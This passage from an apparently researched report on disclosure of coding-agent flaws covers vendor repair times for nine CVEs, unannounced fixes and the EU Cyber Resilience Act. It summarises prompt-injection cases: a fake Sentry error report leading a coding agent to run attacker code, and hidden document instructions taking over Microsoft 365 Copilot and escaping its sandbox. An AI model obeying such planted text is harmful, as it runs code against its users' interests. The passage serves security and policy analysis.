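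The series gives much better evidence about repairs before publication than after it. The posts record the state of each product on one day and don't systematically track later changes, so they can't show how many of the five vendors acted because of the publicity. Windsurf, which Cognition bought in July 2025, gives some reason to doubt that one embarrassing post makes a vendor quick to respond to the next report. When Wiz published GhostApproval almost a year later, Windsurf again had no fix.

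Publicity had a clearer effect on the fourth measure. Amazon had repaired command-execution flaws in Q Developer without giving them CVE identifiers. In October 2025, its cloud division published a security bulletin on Q Developer and Kiro that named Rehberger's series. The posts apparently led Amazon to tell its customers about the earlier repairs.

### Time to fix for nine CVEs

The table below gives dates for nine flaws with CVE identifiers. The report dates come from the finders' accounts, and the fix dates come from those accounts or the vendors' releases. For CVE-2025-54135, The Hacker News (2025) confirms that Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Where Wiz gave only a date range for its reports to several vendors, the table shows that range.

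| Identifier | Product | Report | Fix | Publication | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-55284 | Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | 6 June 2025 | 11 August 2025 | 11 |
| CVE-2025-54136 | Cursor | 16 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 13 |
| CVE-2025-61260 | Codex | 7 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 1 December 2025 | 13 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 19 |
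| CVE-2025-54135 | Cursor | 7 July 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 22 |
| CVE-2026-50549 | Cursor | 12 February to 5 March 2026 | 2 April 2026 | 5 June 2026 | 28 to 49 |
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 44 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 61 |
| CVE-2026-12958 | Amazon Q Developer | 12 February to 5 March 2026 | 27 May 2026 | By 8 July 2026 | 83 to 104 |

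The median repair time is 22 days. The average is between 33 and 37 days, depending on when Wiz sent its reports, compared with Project Zero's average of 52 days in 2021. Makers of coding agents release new versions constantly, many agents update themselves, and several of these repairs only added an approval prompt or moved a check earlier. An operating system takes longer to test. The faster times therefore don't show that makers of agents take security more seriously.

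The nine cases are also few and unrepresentative. Finders who publish a full timeline tend to be companies and experienced researchers, whose reports vendors may handle faster than others. More importantly, a flaw usually gets a CVE identifier after the vendor has accepted it, so the table leaves out most of the refusals. Publication did not come before the fix in any of the nine cases. The table can show how fast vendors repair flaws they accept, but not whether publication would have sped up repair of the rest.

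Eight flaws without identifiers, covered elsewhere in this history, give a less favourable result. Four were fixed: the flaw in Claude Code's startup hook in 36 days, one in OpenCode in about a month, and the two Plugin4Shell cases in the times given above. The other four had no fix when the finders published: Plugin4Shell in Copilot and Gemini CLI, and GhostApproval in Augment and Windsurf. If a flaw without a fix counts as taking longer than any fixed one, the median for all 17 is between 28 and 44 days. These eight aren't a random sample either, but including them shows how much the choice of cases affects the result.

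The OpenCode case also shows how a vendor can repair a flaw without admitting to one. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent from the company Anomaly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Pillar Security told the company at the end of August that a hostile MCP server could run commands on Windows machines during login. As in the mcp-remote flaw, the program passed a login address to the system without making it safe. Anomaly replied a month later that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. On 28 September, it released a fixed version without a CVE or an advisory.

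Pillar published on 19 October and warned that scanners would not detect the vulnerable versions. OpenCode did well on the first two measures, because it fixed the flaw in about a month, three weeks before Pillar published. It failed on the fourth, and users who had not updated depended on Pillar's report. Public disclosure may have contributed nothing to the repair, but it may have provided almost all the warning users received.

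Repair times may grow as more reports arrive. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October release and passed 4,000 CVEs for the year. The column attributes this volume to bug hunting with language models. Attackers were known to be using only one of the October flaws before the release. When a vendor has many flaws to fix, a publication date affects the order of repairs as well as their speed, so the vendor may fix a modest flaw with a deadline before a worse one without one.

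### Pressure on weaknesses in the weights

In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, pressure works because the vendor can pay C(τ) and get a patch. No vendor can buy a complete patch, at any price or by any date, for a language model's tendency to follow planted text. A deadline can still make the vendor act, but the cheapest fix that stops the published demonstration may be narrow.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack that the security company Tenet demonstrated using Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. An attacker could put a fake error report into Sentry, and a developer's coding agent that read the report could run the attacker's code, even if the developer had told it to ignore untrusted data. Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" and declined to fix the cause. Instead, it added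 a filter that blocks one particular string.

By the first two measures, this looks like a partial success, since Sentry changed something after the report. It does poorly on the third because an attacker can choose different words. Sentry also couldn't repair the agent or its model, because it controls neither. The agent's maker could limit what the agent can do after reading a report, and the model's developer could train the model to resist attacks more often, but neither can reliably filter what Sentry sends. With responsibility divided this way, it is unclear who should face a deadline.

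Disclosure works much as it does for other software when planted text exploits a fault in code. Researchers at Rubrik, a data security company, used instructions hidden in a document to take control of Microsoft 365 Copilot and escape the sandbox where it ran code. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* (2026) traces the escape to a path-checking error in the software that runs Microsoft's cloud containers. Rubrik reported it in February 2026, and Microsoft finished the repair on its servers in April, paid $48,000 and issued CVE-2026-32193. The repair closed the escape route without needing to stop Copilot from following instructions hidden in documents.

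The large drop in successful attacks between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests that model developers improve resistance, but the improvement comes with the next model and not in response to a particular report. The second measure is therefore hard to apply, because no release date marks the repair of a given flaw. Friendly Fire showed that a newer model can also keep the weakness.

Anthropic publishes measured rates of successful prompt injection for its models, and few software vendors publish anything similar about their code. These figures let customers compare models and may put public pressure on developers to compete, without a disclosure deadline. But developers already had other reasons to reduce injection, and no study separates the effect of publishing results from those motives. Users also can't learn from a rate whether a specific, recently reported attack still works.

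### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act adds legal pressure. It sets security rules for "products with digital elements", which include software that companies supply in the EU. Most of the rules apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, six days before AIR published Plugin4Shell. These duties also cover products already on the market.

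A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it becomes aware that attackers are actively exploiting it. The reports go through a common platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

- an early warning within 24 hours,
- a fuller notification within 72 hours,
- a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available.

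The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents. A manufacturer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and similar programs very probably fall under the Act, because companies supply them commercially to European users. Programs that are free or have public source code are still covered if the company earns money in connection with the product. A hobby project that nobody sells would usually be exempt. It is less clear whether the Act covers purely hosted agents. It covers remote processing when the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to work, which would include Anthropic's servers behind Claude Code. A service that users reach only through a website may fall under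 different rules.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for behaviour that the vendor intended. If criminals used a project like the one in GhostApproval against users of a coding agent, the agent's maker might have to report the attack even if it had closed a researcher's report as informative. The word "susceptibility" could also cover an agent whose model follows planted text, and the Act allows the final report to describe a mitigating measure where no correction exists. These readings are plausible, but regulators and courts have yet to test them on coding agents.

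The reporting duty would not have helped with most of the flaws in this section. It applies only when there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and Sakis, citing The Register, found no known attack using Plugin4Shell. A vendor also has to notice an attack before it can report one. Reports to the authorities are not public, so researchers may not see them.

The duties that apply from December 2027 relate more directly to the four measures. Manufacturers will have to repair vulnerabilities without delay, have a policy for coordinated disclosure and, once an update is available, publish information about the flaws it fixes. In justified cases, they may postpone publication until users have had a chance to update. Anthropic's omission of Plugin4Shell from its release notes and Anomaly's unannounced fix would be difficult to defend under this rule.

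The Act will also require companies to provide security support for as long as a product is expected to be used, normally at least five years. A company could then no longer respond to a vulnerability report simply by retiring an agent that people still use, as Google did with Gemini CLI. But the requirement generally applies only to products supplied from December 2027, or substantially changed after that date, so it does not help existing Gemini CLI users.
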